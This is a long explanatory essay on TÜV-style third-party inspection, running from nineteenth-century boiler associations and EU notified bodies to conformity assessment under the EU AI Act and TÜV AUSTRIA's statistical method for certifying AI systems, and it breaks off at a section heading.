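# TÜV-style third-party inspection as a model for auditing AI

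## From boiler inspection to notified bodies, 1866 to 2019

The TÜV organisations are independent German and Austrian companies that test, inspect and certify products, installations and management systems. TÜV stands for Technischer Überwachungsverein, "technical inspection association", and most Germans know the name from the roadworthiness test for cars. The companies descend from, or took their name from, associations that factory owners set up in the nineteenth century to stop steam boilers from exploding. Much of their work now falls under European Union product law, in which private bodies check products against requirements that legislators set. The EU's AI Act extends this arrangement to some AI systems.

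### The boiler associations

On 28 January 1865, a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and badly injuring four men. The shell had cracked, the water ran low and the pressure rose. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but the more liberal Grand Duchy of Baden, to which Mannheim belonged, had no inspections. On 6 January 1866, a group of 22 Baden businessmen founded a company to inspect and insure boilers, according to *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, from the Mannheim history trail Meile der Innovationen.

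Few owners joined until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all of them to do so. The association could then afford an engineer, Carl Isambert, who found design faults, wedged safety valves and staff who did not know how to run their boilers. A year later he told the members that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. Isambert had no binding standard to apply. Common principles for testing materials came only in 1881 and guidelines for calculating boiler shells in 1884, so for some fifteen years the inspectors decided what counted as a sound boiler.

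According to TÜV Rheinland's anniversary history, Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from about three explosions per 10,000 boilers to one. Inspection does not account for the whole fall, since boilermaking improved over the same years and the associations also ran schools for stokers. But the fall was enough to persuade the German states, which around 1900 began to hand their own inspection duties to the associations. The states saved money, and the factories kept officials off their premises. By then, according to TÜV NORD, 28 associations with 273 engineers oversaw 89,000 boilers. The associations later inspected lifts, electrical installations and cars as well.

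The Nazi regime put the associations under central control and named them TÜV, in 1936 or 1938 depending on the account. They regained their autonomy after the war. Much later, Germany opened vehicle inspection to competition, and then in 2002 a federal ordinance allowed any authorised body, not just a TÜV, to inspect boilers, pressure vessels and lifts. TÜV Rheinland had already moved its commercial business into a stock corporation in 1993, with the old association as sole shareholder. After many mergers, three large groups remain: TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD. Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein* also lists smaller companies in Thuringia, Saarland and Austria. The TÜV companies compete with each other and with outsiders such as Dekra.

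The Mannheim founders jointly paid for the inspection of their own boilers, and an explosion at one member's works was bad for all of them. Later, companies sold certificates in a market, to customers rather than members.

### The European system, link by link

The EU adopted the outline of its present system in 1985, under the name "New Approach", and recast it in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, a set of common rules for product laws. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* (Winau, Kaiser and colleagues) describes the basic idea as giving private bodies a public task under state supervision, which saves public money and draws on expertise the state may lack.

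The law contains only essential requirements, meaning results that a product must achieve. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Pressure Equipment Directive, requires for example that a vessel have suitable protective devices if its pressure could foreseeably exceed the allowable limit, but it doesn't specify which valve to fit. The engineering detail is in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the European Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker may use its own solution instead, but must describe it in the technical documentation and show that it meets the essential requirements.

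The next step is conformity assessment, which checks whether the product meets the requirements. The EU has procedures for this, called modules and lettered A to H, and each product law specifies which ones a manufacturer may use. Under module A, internal control, the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. The other modules used for pressure equipment involve a notified body.

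To become a notified body, a testing company has to show that it is competent and independent. It usually does this through accreditation. In Germany, the national accreditation body DAkkS examines the company and formally attests its competence. A public authority then notifies the company. According to *Notification*, by Germany's network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this means telling the Commission and the other member states that the company may carry out assessments under a particular law. A company notified only for boilers therefore may not certify implants.

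If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement, though many buyers take it for an inspector's approval, and for simple products no outsider has checked the product at all. If a notified body has supervised production, its four-digit number appears beside the marking. Finally, in market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale and can order a maker to withdraw them. For pressure equipment, the maker must keep the file available to these authorities for ten years.

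Within this system, a notified body can test a product by measuring a specimen, or it can certify a management system by reading the manufacturer's procedures, interviewing staff and sampling records to see whether the factory follows those procedures. Certifying the system scales better because one audit covers thousands of items, but the auditor has to infer the quality of the products from the quality of the process, and the quality of the process from the records.

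### A boiler of 500 litres at 10 bar

Take a steam boiler that holds 500 litres and may run at up to 10 bar. It makes steam hotter than 110 °C and holds more than 2 litres, so the directive treats it as heated equipment with a risk of overheating. The hazard score is volume times maximum allowable pressure:

500 litres × 10 bar = 5,000 bar-litres

Annex II's chart for such equipment sets the border between categories III and IV at 3,000 bar-litres, so the boiler belongs in category IV, the highest. Most steam boilers do, according to *Manufacturing*, a guide from the boiler maker Bosch. A 4-litre boiler at the same pressure would come to 40 bar-litres and fall into category I, where the maker needs only module A.

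In category IV internal control is no longer available. The maker can choose among four routes, all with a notified body:

| Route | What the notified body does |
|---|---|
| B (production type) + D | Examines the design and a specimen, then approves and audits the quality system for production |
| B (production type) + F | Examines the design and a specimen, then examines and tests every boiler built to it |
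| G | Examines the design and tests the individual boiler |
| H1 | Approves and audits a quality system that covers design, production and final testing, and examines the design as well |

Manufacturers choose a module mostly for business reasons. Module G suits a one-off product, while a series manufacturer will prefer to have the type approved once and the factory audited after that. Bosch uses type examination for most products and individual approval for custom boilers.

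Under Module B, the notified body reviews the drawings, calculations and risk analysis, assesses unusual materials, checks that the welders are qualified, and tests a specimen. Its certificate is valid for ten years, during which the maker must report any modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. Whichever route the maker takes, the finished boiler must withstand a pressure test, normally with water, at no less than 1.43 times its maximum allowable pressure. For this boiler, that means 14.3 bar, or more if a second formula, which accounts for operating temperature, gives a higher figure.

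The directive also makes it somewhat harder for makers to shop around for a certificate. A maker who applies for type examination must declare in writing that no other notified body has received the same application, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. The public learns less, because the body may release its evaluation report only with the maker's consent.

Third-party inspection works as well as it does for boilers because anyone can compute the hazard from two numbers on the dataplate, a second inspector with a good gauge would get the same reading as the first, and the maker has fixed the boiler's purpose in advance. A boiler designed to make steam at up to 10 bar will not turn out a year later to be capable of something else.

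### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, and TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design, which specified Nusil medical gel. But PIP had been filling implants with a different gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

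TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never ordered an examination of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 medical devices directive required of a notified body.

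In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. The directive provided only that it "may" make unannounced visits. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from them.

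The legislators chose to write "may". For some category II pressure equipment, well below the 500-litre boiler, module A2 requires the notified body to make unannounced visits and take samples. On this point, the rules for surgical implants were less strict than those for medium-sized pressure vessels.

National courts then reached different conclusions. The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. Winau and colleagues report that in a later PIP case the court also rejected the argument that the contract between maker and notified body protects patients, since the maker buys the assessment to gain market access.

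Claimants did better in France, where an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable on 11 February 2021. According to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), this was the first appeal ruling to do so. More than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris appeal court also found the company liable in May, though Le Quotidien du Médecin noted that it limited liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

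In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but produced about 20,000 gel implants. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, considered this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). Auditors had told criminal investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department. TÜV Rheinland had argued that nobody could see the shortfall at a glance. An auditor would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of materials, calculate how much the implants needed and allow for existing stock, which made sense only if the auditor was already suspicious. The company also pointed out that PIP's reported rupture rate, around 0.04 per cent, was in line with other makers' until late 2009.

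That argument deserves some weight, but a body that must investigate only when it sees evidence, and has no duty to look for it, can follow the rules for years while a fraud goes on. The French courts avoided this problem by treating paperwork the auditors already had as the evidence.

The same ruling of 25 May 2023 partly overturned the Aix judgment. The appeal judges had held TÜV Rheinland liable for certificates from April 2001, although they found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland stressed that the litigation had been sent back to an appeal court in Lyon, and that criminal courts had found the company was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the same rulings as definitive confirmation of liability. The newspaper's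 account is the more accurate on the principle of liability, because the Cour de cassation ruled again in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). The courts still had to settle the period of liability, which affects how many women can claim.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale, near Brumadinho, and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. The subsidiary was working as an engineering consultant under Brazilian dam safety rules, not as an EU notified body. The disaster is therefore not evidence against the European system itself, though it is relevant to the business of selling inspections.

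According to Brazilian prosecutors, the engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, the sudden loss of strength that turns wet mining waste into a fluid. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers signed anyway. State prosecutors charged sixteen people with homicide in January 2020, eleven from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and federal prosecutors renewed the charges in January 2023 after the case had moved to the federal courts. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. If the prosecutors are right, the inspectors' own calculation had shown that the safety factor at Brumadinho was too low.

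### Who chooses and pays the inspector

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, and Vale hired TÜV SÜD. EU law lets a manufacturer apply to the notified body of its choice. Winau and colleagues note that notified bodies act in the public interest but are also businesses whose customers are the manufacturers they assess. A body that refuses a certificate may lose a client, while a bad certificate mostly harms other people, often years later. Reputation, liability and the threat of losing its notified status give the body reasons to be strict, but the two cases do not establish how strong those incentives are. No court found that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its business. In the Brumadinho case, prosecutors allege that commercial pressure played a part.

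The EU responded mainly by tightening the inspector's duties. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices add unannounced audits to their routine. Its reason, according to the text in the legal database Lexaris, was that their practices differed too much. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such audits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests on product samples. It also limits how long the same lead auditor may audit one manufacturer, generally to three consecutive years, and involves the Commission and other member states in vetting notified bodies. These rules close the gap that the Schmitt judgment exposed, but the manufacturer still selects and pays the notified body.

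The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new regime for two years. In that group, they allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers returned unannounced to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

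Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Under the new regime, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

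The Gujarat trial is much better evidence than a scandal, because the control plants show what the same auditing market produced without the reform. But the trial tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot separate their effects. Gujarat's regulator was also weaker than the authorities that supervise European notified bodies, and the bias there may have been unusually large. Finally, repeat measurements work only for quantities that a second engineer can go back and measure, such as the dust in a chimney or the pressure in a boiler.

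## Conformity assessment in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI much as the EU regulates boilers. The provider of a risky system would have to show that the system met legal requirements, then put a CE marking on it, before selling it. Some AI was already part of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, and the Commission wanted to spare their makers a second assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work at the accreditation body DAkkS, traces this aim to a Commission white paper of 2020. One assessment can in principle serve both the AI Act and most of the sector laws, because they follow the same template, the New Legislative Framework.

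For stand-alone AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Commission had no existing procedure to adopt. It proposed leaving these assessments to the providers, except for remote biometric identification. In the explanatory memorandum, it argued that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Strict enforcement after market entry was supposed to compensate. Legislators kept this division in the final Act, in force since August 2024, and described it as a solution for the initial phase.

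### Who checks what

The requirements are the same on every route. A high-risk AI system needs risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for its users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 sets out who checks them:

| Type of system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Provider chooses between internal control (Annex VI) and a notified body (Annex VII) |
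| Biometric, with standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement | Internal control (Annex VI) |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The sector's own procedure, with the AI requirements added |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | None under the AI Act; sector law is to take over the requirements |

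Common specifications are rules that the Commission can write if the standards bodies do not produce the standards. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The Act treats emotion recognition as biometric. The provider of a camera system that reads museum visitors' emotions from their faces, for example, may assess its own system only if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it has followed them in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it.

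Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment, one of the areas in Annex III. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow preparatory work, but the exemption does not apply here because a ranking influences who gets the job. Under Annex VI the provider assesses the software itself, and nobody outside the company has to examine it before employers use it. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system the way the documentation describes. It then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

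When standards are missing, therefore, an outside inspector must assess the museum system, while the maker of the hiring software still assesses its own product with only the general wording of the law to go by.

### What a notified body examines

Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VII largely mirrors module H1 from the boiler example. The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system, including its procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation.

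For this second step, the provider must give the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data the body needs, remotely if appropriate. The body can ask for more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if the assessment requires it, all other reasonable means have failed, and the body has given reasons for the request. Trade secret law still applies. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

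After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. Unlike the Medical Device Regulation, Annex VII does not require these audits to be unannounced. The notified body has to test the system itself only if it finds the provider's own tests unsatisfactory, though even this duty is stricter than any TÜV Rheinland had with PIP.

A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product, compared with ten for a boiler type. The notified body can renew it after reassessing the system.

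### When an update makes a new system

A boiler stays much the same for years, but a provider may retrain an AI system overnight. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider described in advance do not require a new assessment, so a system can keep learning within limits already assessed.

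A provider with a certificate under Annex VII must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment, and pays for it if so.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias and changes how it explains its results. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment. Ferrario proposes that a system persists only if its function, its trustworthiness requirements and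 its measured level of trustworthiness all stay the same. By that test, the triage software has become a new system unless the provider had planned the changes in advance.

The proposal would make providers write down what they have promised, which is useful. But the third condition combines accuracy, fairness, robustness and the rest into a single level, so somebody would have to decide how to weigh accuracy against fairness, and the AI Act provides no rule for doing so.

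Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. If one version causes harm, authorities have to decide whether a recall should extend to a reseller's variant. For boilers, authorities can answer most such questions by referring to the approved type.

The 2026 amendments make this gap more important. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply need no assessment until their design changes significantly. According to a recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. The recital doesn't specify how to determine whether two AI systems are of the same type and model. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has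 a good reason to sell one unit early and to call later versions the same type and model.

### Late standards, late authorities

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop the harmonised standards. They missed the original deadline, and the work continued into 2026. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. Germany passed its implementing law only in July 2026. The government's draft had given the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur.

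The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The stated reasons were that standards and authorities were not ready in time. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

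Late standards are a particular problem for providers of biometric systems, who must all use a notified body until standards or common specifications cover all the requirements. A testing company cannot become a notified body until a national authority designates it. In 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation could begin in early 2027 if legislators moved quickly. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the AI in medical devices before the August 2028 deadline. Biometric providers would have less than a year, because their deadline is December 2027.

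The 2026 regulation is meant to speed up designation. A company that wants designation under both the AI Act and a sector law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the sector law allows this. The regulation also introduces a list of codes that define what each body may assess. To certify the museum's emotion reader, a body would apply for two codes, one for emotion recognition and one for systems that process images and video. There are separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including AI agents.

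In the meantime, notified bodies that already work under a sector law may assess AI in products covered by that law, provided that their notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for product AI apply. It will help manufacturers who want an early certificate, but it won't cover the rush just before those rules apply.

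Under a new rule, the Commission chooses the inspector for some high-risk AI systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model, and the system needs a third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf. The same applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment at once if the body does the job badly. The rule resembles the assignment of auditors in the Gujarat trial, but it covers few cases because most high-risk systems outside regulated products don't need a notified body.

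### Borrowed procedures

Jacobs and colleagues object that AI in regulated products goes through sector procedures that legislators chose with physical hazards in mind, often before anyone expected the products to contain AI. Under Article 43 as adopted in 2024, a notified body had to check the technical documentation but not the quality management system, unless the sector law required it. If a manufacturer combined modules B and C, for instance, the notified body would examine a specimen, but nobody from outside would audit the organisation.

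Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inadequate for AI systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. It covers the system on one day, and what happens afterwards depends on how the company monitors it and responds to surprises. Auditing only the company is no better, as PIP's certified quality system showed. Jacobs and colleagues want both checks. They warned that the Commission's first draft of the amendments would have added the audit of the organisation but dropped the compulsory examination of the AI system, so that under module H an inspector could have approved the paperwork without testing anything.

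The final law avoids this. It adds the quality system and the later surveillance audits, and keeps the rules on data access, tests and model access. The DAkkS article appeared on 17 July 2026, and the amending regulation made the article's main procedural objection out of date a week later.

The 2026 amendments do not resolve another objection raised by Jacobs and colleagues. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the sector law requires a third-party assessment of the product, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such an assessment, even when they belong to a dangerous class. They give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnoses or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill a patient. Because the device rules don't require a notified body to assess this software, it is also exempt from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues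 think the legislators probably did not intend this.

Some manufacturers want to leave the shared system altogether, and machine makers have succeeded. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so they will follow only machinery law, but the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, as part of a wider reform of the device rules. The July 2026 regulation did not adopt it, and the question was still in dispute in December 2026. The case for the move is that device makers would deal with one law and notified bodies would need one designation. Team-NB warned that full application of the AI Act might force its members to repeat the designation process from the beginning. The case against is that, according to the AI Act's recitals, sector laws for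 machinery and medical devices do not deal with risks specific to AI. Much depends on what AI requirements the Commission would adopt instead. Notified bodies already examine the riskier devices and would continue to do so, so the dispute is more about what the inspection should cover than whether it should happen.

### An emotion reader that certified itself

A trial from Graz gives some idea of what self-assessment involves. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an assessment of the emotion recognition model from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. The team used a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to assess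 only reliability and fairness.

They first rebuilt the old model, which had to distinguish anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a blind guess. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The documentation had reported accuracy but included nothing to indicate this uncertainty. There were also no demographic labels, so nobody could have checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

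The team then built a larger model, added training images and used other software to label the faces by race, gender and age. The new model reached 68 per cent accuracy, above the target of 60 per cent, and 79 per cent confidence. It did better on women than on men by 3.6 percentage points, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46 per cent. The team accepted this because it had found no more images of old people and they were not the installation's main audience. It concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

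The exercise improved the system and showed that testing finds things that documents leave out. It is less convincing as a certification, because the same people built the model, judged which gaps were acceptable and declared that it had passed. They also count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but a model that is 79 per cent confident and 68 per cent correct is overconfident, if both figures are averages over the same images. An outside assessor might well have asked about that and about the visitors over 70.

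Autischer and colleagues do not claim that their system complies with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and they would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after market entry and a formal conformity assessment. Article 43 also bars providers of biometric systems, including emotion recognition, from carrying out that assessment themselves without harmonised standards.

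### How much outside checking

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory independent audits in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute on digital society. They argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight in areas such as education, employment and migration. They also want regular re-audits and the participation of people affected by the systems. They object that large companies dominate the committees that write the standards, while civil society groups often attend only as observers. A company could thus help write a standard and then certify its own compliance with it.

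Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company in the TÜV NORD group. TÜV-Verband, the trade association, also wants more third-party checks. In its comments on the 2021 draft, it pointed out that AI can make a product more dangerous without moving it into a class that requires outside inspection. Jacobs and colleagues later made the same point in detail. The argument is sound, but TÜV-Verband's members sell inspections, and more mandatory checks could bring them business. DAkkS, which accredits the inspectors, has a similar but weaker interest.

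Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they mainly give the EU more time.

Raposo's complaint is about how much the law demands, and the Weizenbaum paper's is about who verifies compliance, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. A legislator could address both complaints by shortening the list of requirements and having an outsider check each one. For hiring software, the Act currently has a long list of requirements and no outside check before sale.

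There is no evidence yet on how well providers will assess themselves, since the obligation only begins in December 2027. The Gujarat trial suggests that outside auditors would not be enough on their own if providers chose and paid them.

The Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring and the other Annex III areas by delegated act, without a new law. When it does, it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But testing companies have little reason to build that capacity while the law requires third-party assessment for so few stand-alone systems. The shortage then becomes an argument for leaving the assessments with the providers.

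## The TÜV organisations' own AI certificates, 2019 to 2026

TÜV companies were developing their own voluntary AI certificates well before the AI Act required anyone to assess an AI system. A company buys one to show its customers that an outsider has examined its product, and the inspectors work from criteria they largely wrote themselves.

TÜV AUSTRIA began working on AI certification in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) contains the partners' first audit catalogue. A reviewer quoted in the paper welcomed the catalogue but noted that it covered only applications of low criticality and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre, joined in 2022, and the joint venture TRUSTIFAI began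 bringing the audits to market in 2023.

By then the partners had tried the catalogue in several pilot projects. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes the resulting certificate as the only one on the market that covered both the development process and the quality of the finished AI system. It also reports that even advanced developers struggled to document everything to a certifiable standard.

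### The Trusted AI method

The second edition of the catalogue appeared in September 2025. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. They argue that a figure such as "94 per cent accurate" means little unless the provider also states where the system will be used, what level of performance is good enough, and how it was tested on data not used to train it.

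The provider therefore begins by defining the domain of use. One example in the white paper is a system that detects paint scratches in photographs of metal parts. Its provider has to specify the machine, the sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the photographs. The provider also has to describe how to draw a random test sample, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the test.

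The sampling rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red, and the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. It scores about 80 per cent on a simple random sample, but 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

Next, the provider sets minimum performance requirements, based on the business case, the law and an analysis of what a wrong answer could cause. Accuracy, robustness and fairness can each have a separate minimum, so nobody has to combine them into the single level of trustworthiness that Ferrario's proposal needs. The auditor reviews the provider's reasoning for these minimums, whereas for a boiler the directive fixes the test pressure at 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure. So two AI products could carry the same certificate after passing quite different tests, and a buyer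 would have to read the requirements to find out.

The third step is a statistical test on an independent sample. Auditors then examine how the company built the system and how it plans to run the system. TÜV AUSTRIA lists 21 audit categories for software security, 12 for functional requirements, 9 for ethics and 14 for data protection. The auditors read documentation, interview staff, and inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. They return every year, and the certificate needs renewal after three years. The certificate still covers only supervised learning.

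Auditors examine the development process partly because a test score can be wrong in ways the score doesn't reveal. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of the first version of a pneumonia detector that Rajpurkar published in 2017. The dataset contained 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and the developers split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The model could therefore recognise patients it had already seen. Performance fell when a later version kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set.

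TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found similar mistakes in commercial systems. Some developers put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data. Others tested a product only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant to sell it across Europe. Some used image filters to imitate operating conditions they had never photographed. In some cases a few simple rules would have been enough, without machine learning. These findings are a decent reason to look beyond the score. But Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how many systems the auditors examined or how many failed, so it's hard to judge how strict the audits are.

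### How many tests it takes

In the white paper's worked example, the minimum accuracy is 90 per cent and the system gets 94 per cent of the test cases right. With 100 cases, it fails because a system with a true accuracy of only 90 per cent would do at least this well by luck 11.7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5 per cent. With 200 cases and the same score, the probability drops to 3.2 per cent and the system passes.

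For systems that must hardly ever fail, the same reasoning leads to a simple formula. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the probability that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester who observes no failures needs this probability to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
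|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Someone also has to determine the right answer for every test case. At one minute per case, the cases in the last row would take one person about 5,000 hours.

Even these numbers are minimums. If one test fails, the limit of 1 in 100 requires 473 tests instead of 299. A good system can also fail by bad luck, since one that errs only once in 1,000 cases has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 299 tests. If the red parts have their own limit of 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 of them, which requires a simple random sample of about 1,500 parts.

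The formula assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the defined domain. Three hundred photographs taken during one shift, under the same lamp, provide far less evidence than three hundred independent draws. The domain is also defined less precisely than the formula, because the provider describes it in ordinary prose, which people read differently. Schweighofer and colleagues rely on how an "average informed user" would understand the description, an idea from product liability law.

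Conditions may also change after the test. The white paper includes a theorem that a model's average error can rise by no more than the statistical distance between the old inputs and the new ones, provided that the right answer for any given input stays the same. A provider can therefore monitor the inputs for signs that the error may have risen, without constantly labelling new data. However, that distance is difficult to measure for images and other complex data.

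Finally, the test assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed, so retraining voids its guarantee. The provider cannot solve this by retesting each new version until one passes. If twenty versions are all exactly at the minimum, and each takes a separate test with a 5 per cent risk of error, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a "fallback procedure", in which the provider divides the 5 per cent among the planned versions in advance. With four versions and equal shares, the first must pass at 1.25 per cent. If it passes, its share is added to the second version's, which must then pass at 2.5 per cent. If it fails, its share is lost and the second version must pass at 1.25 per cent.

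This could work for a model that is updated every few months. The hospital that retrained its triage software nightly would go through about thirty versions in a month. If each version got an equal share of the allowed error, the first would have to pass at the 0.17 per cent level, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take 637 tests without a failure instead of 299. Schweighofer and colleagues describe their work on retraining as unfinished.

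### TÜV AI.Lab and a collection of marks

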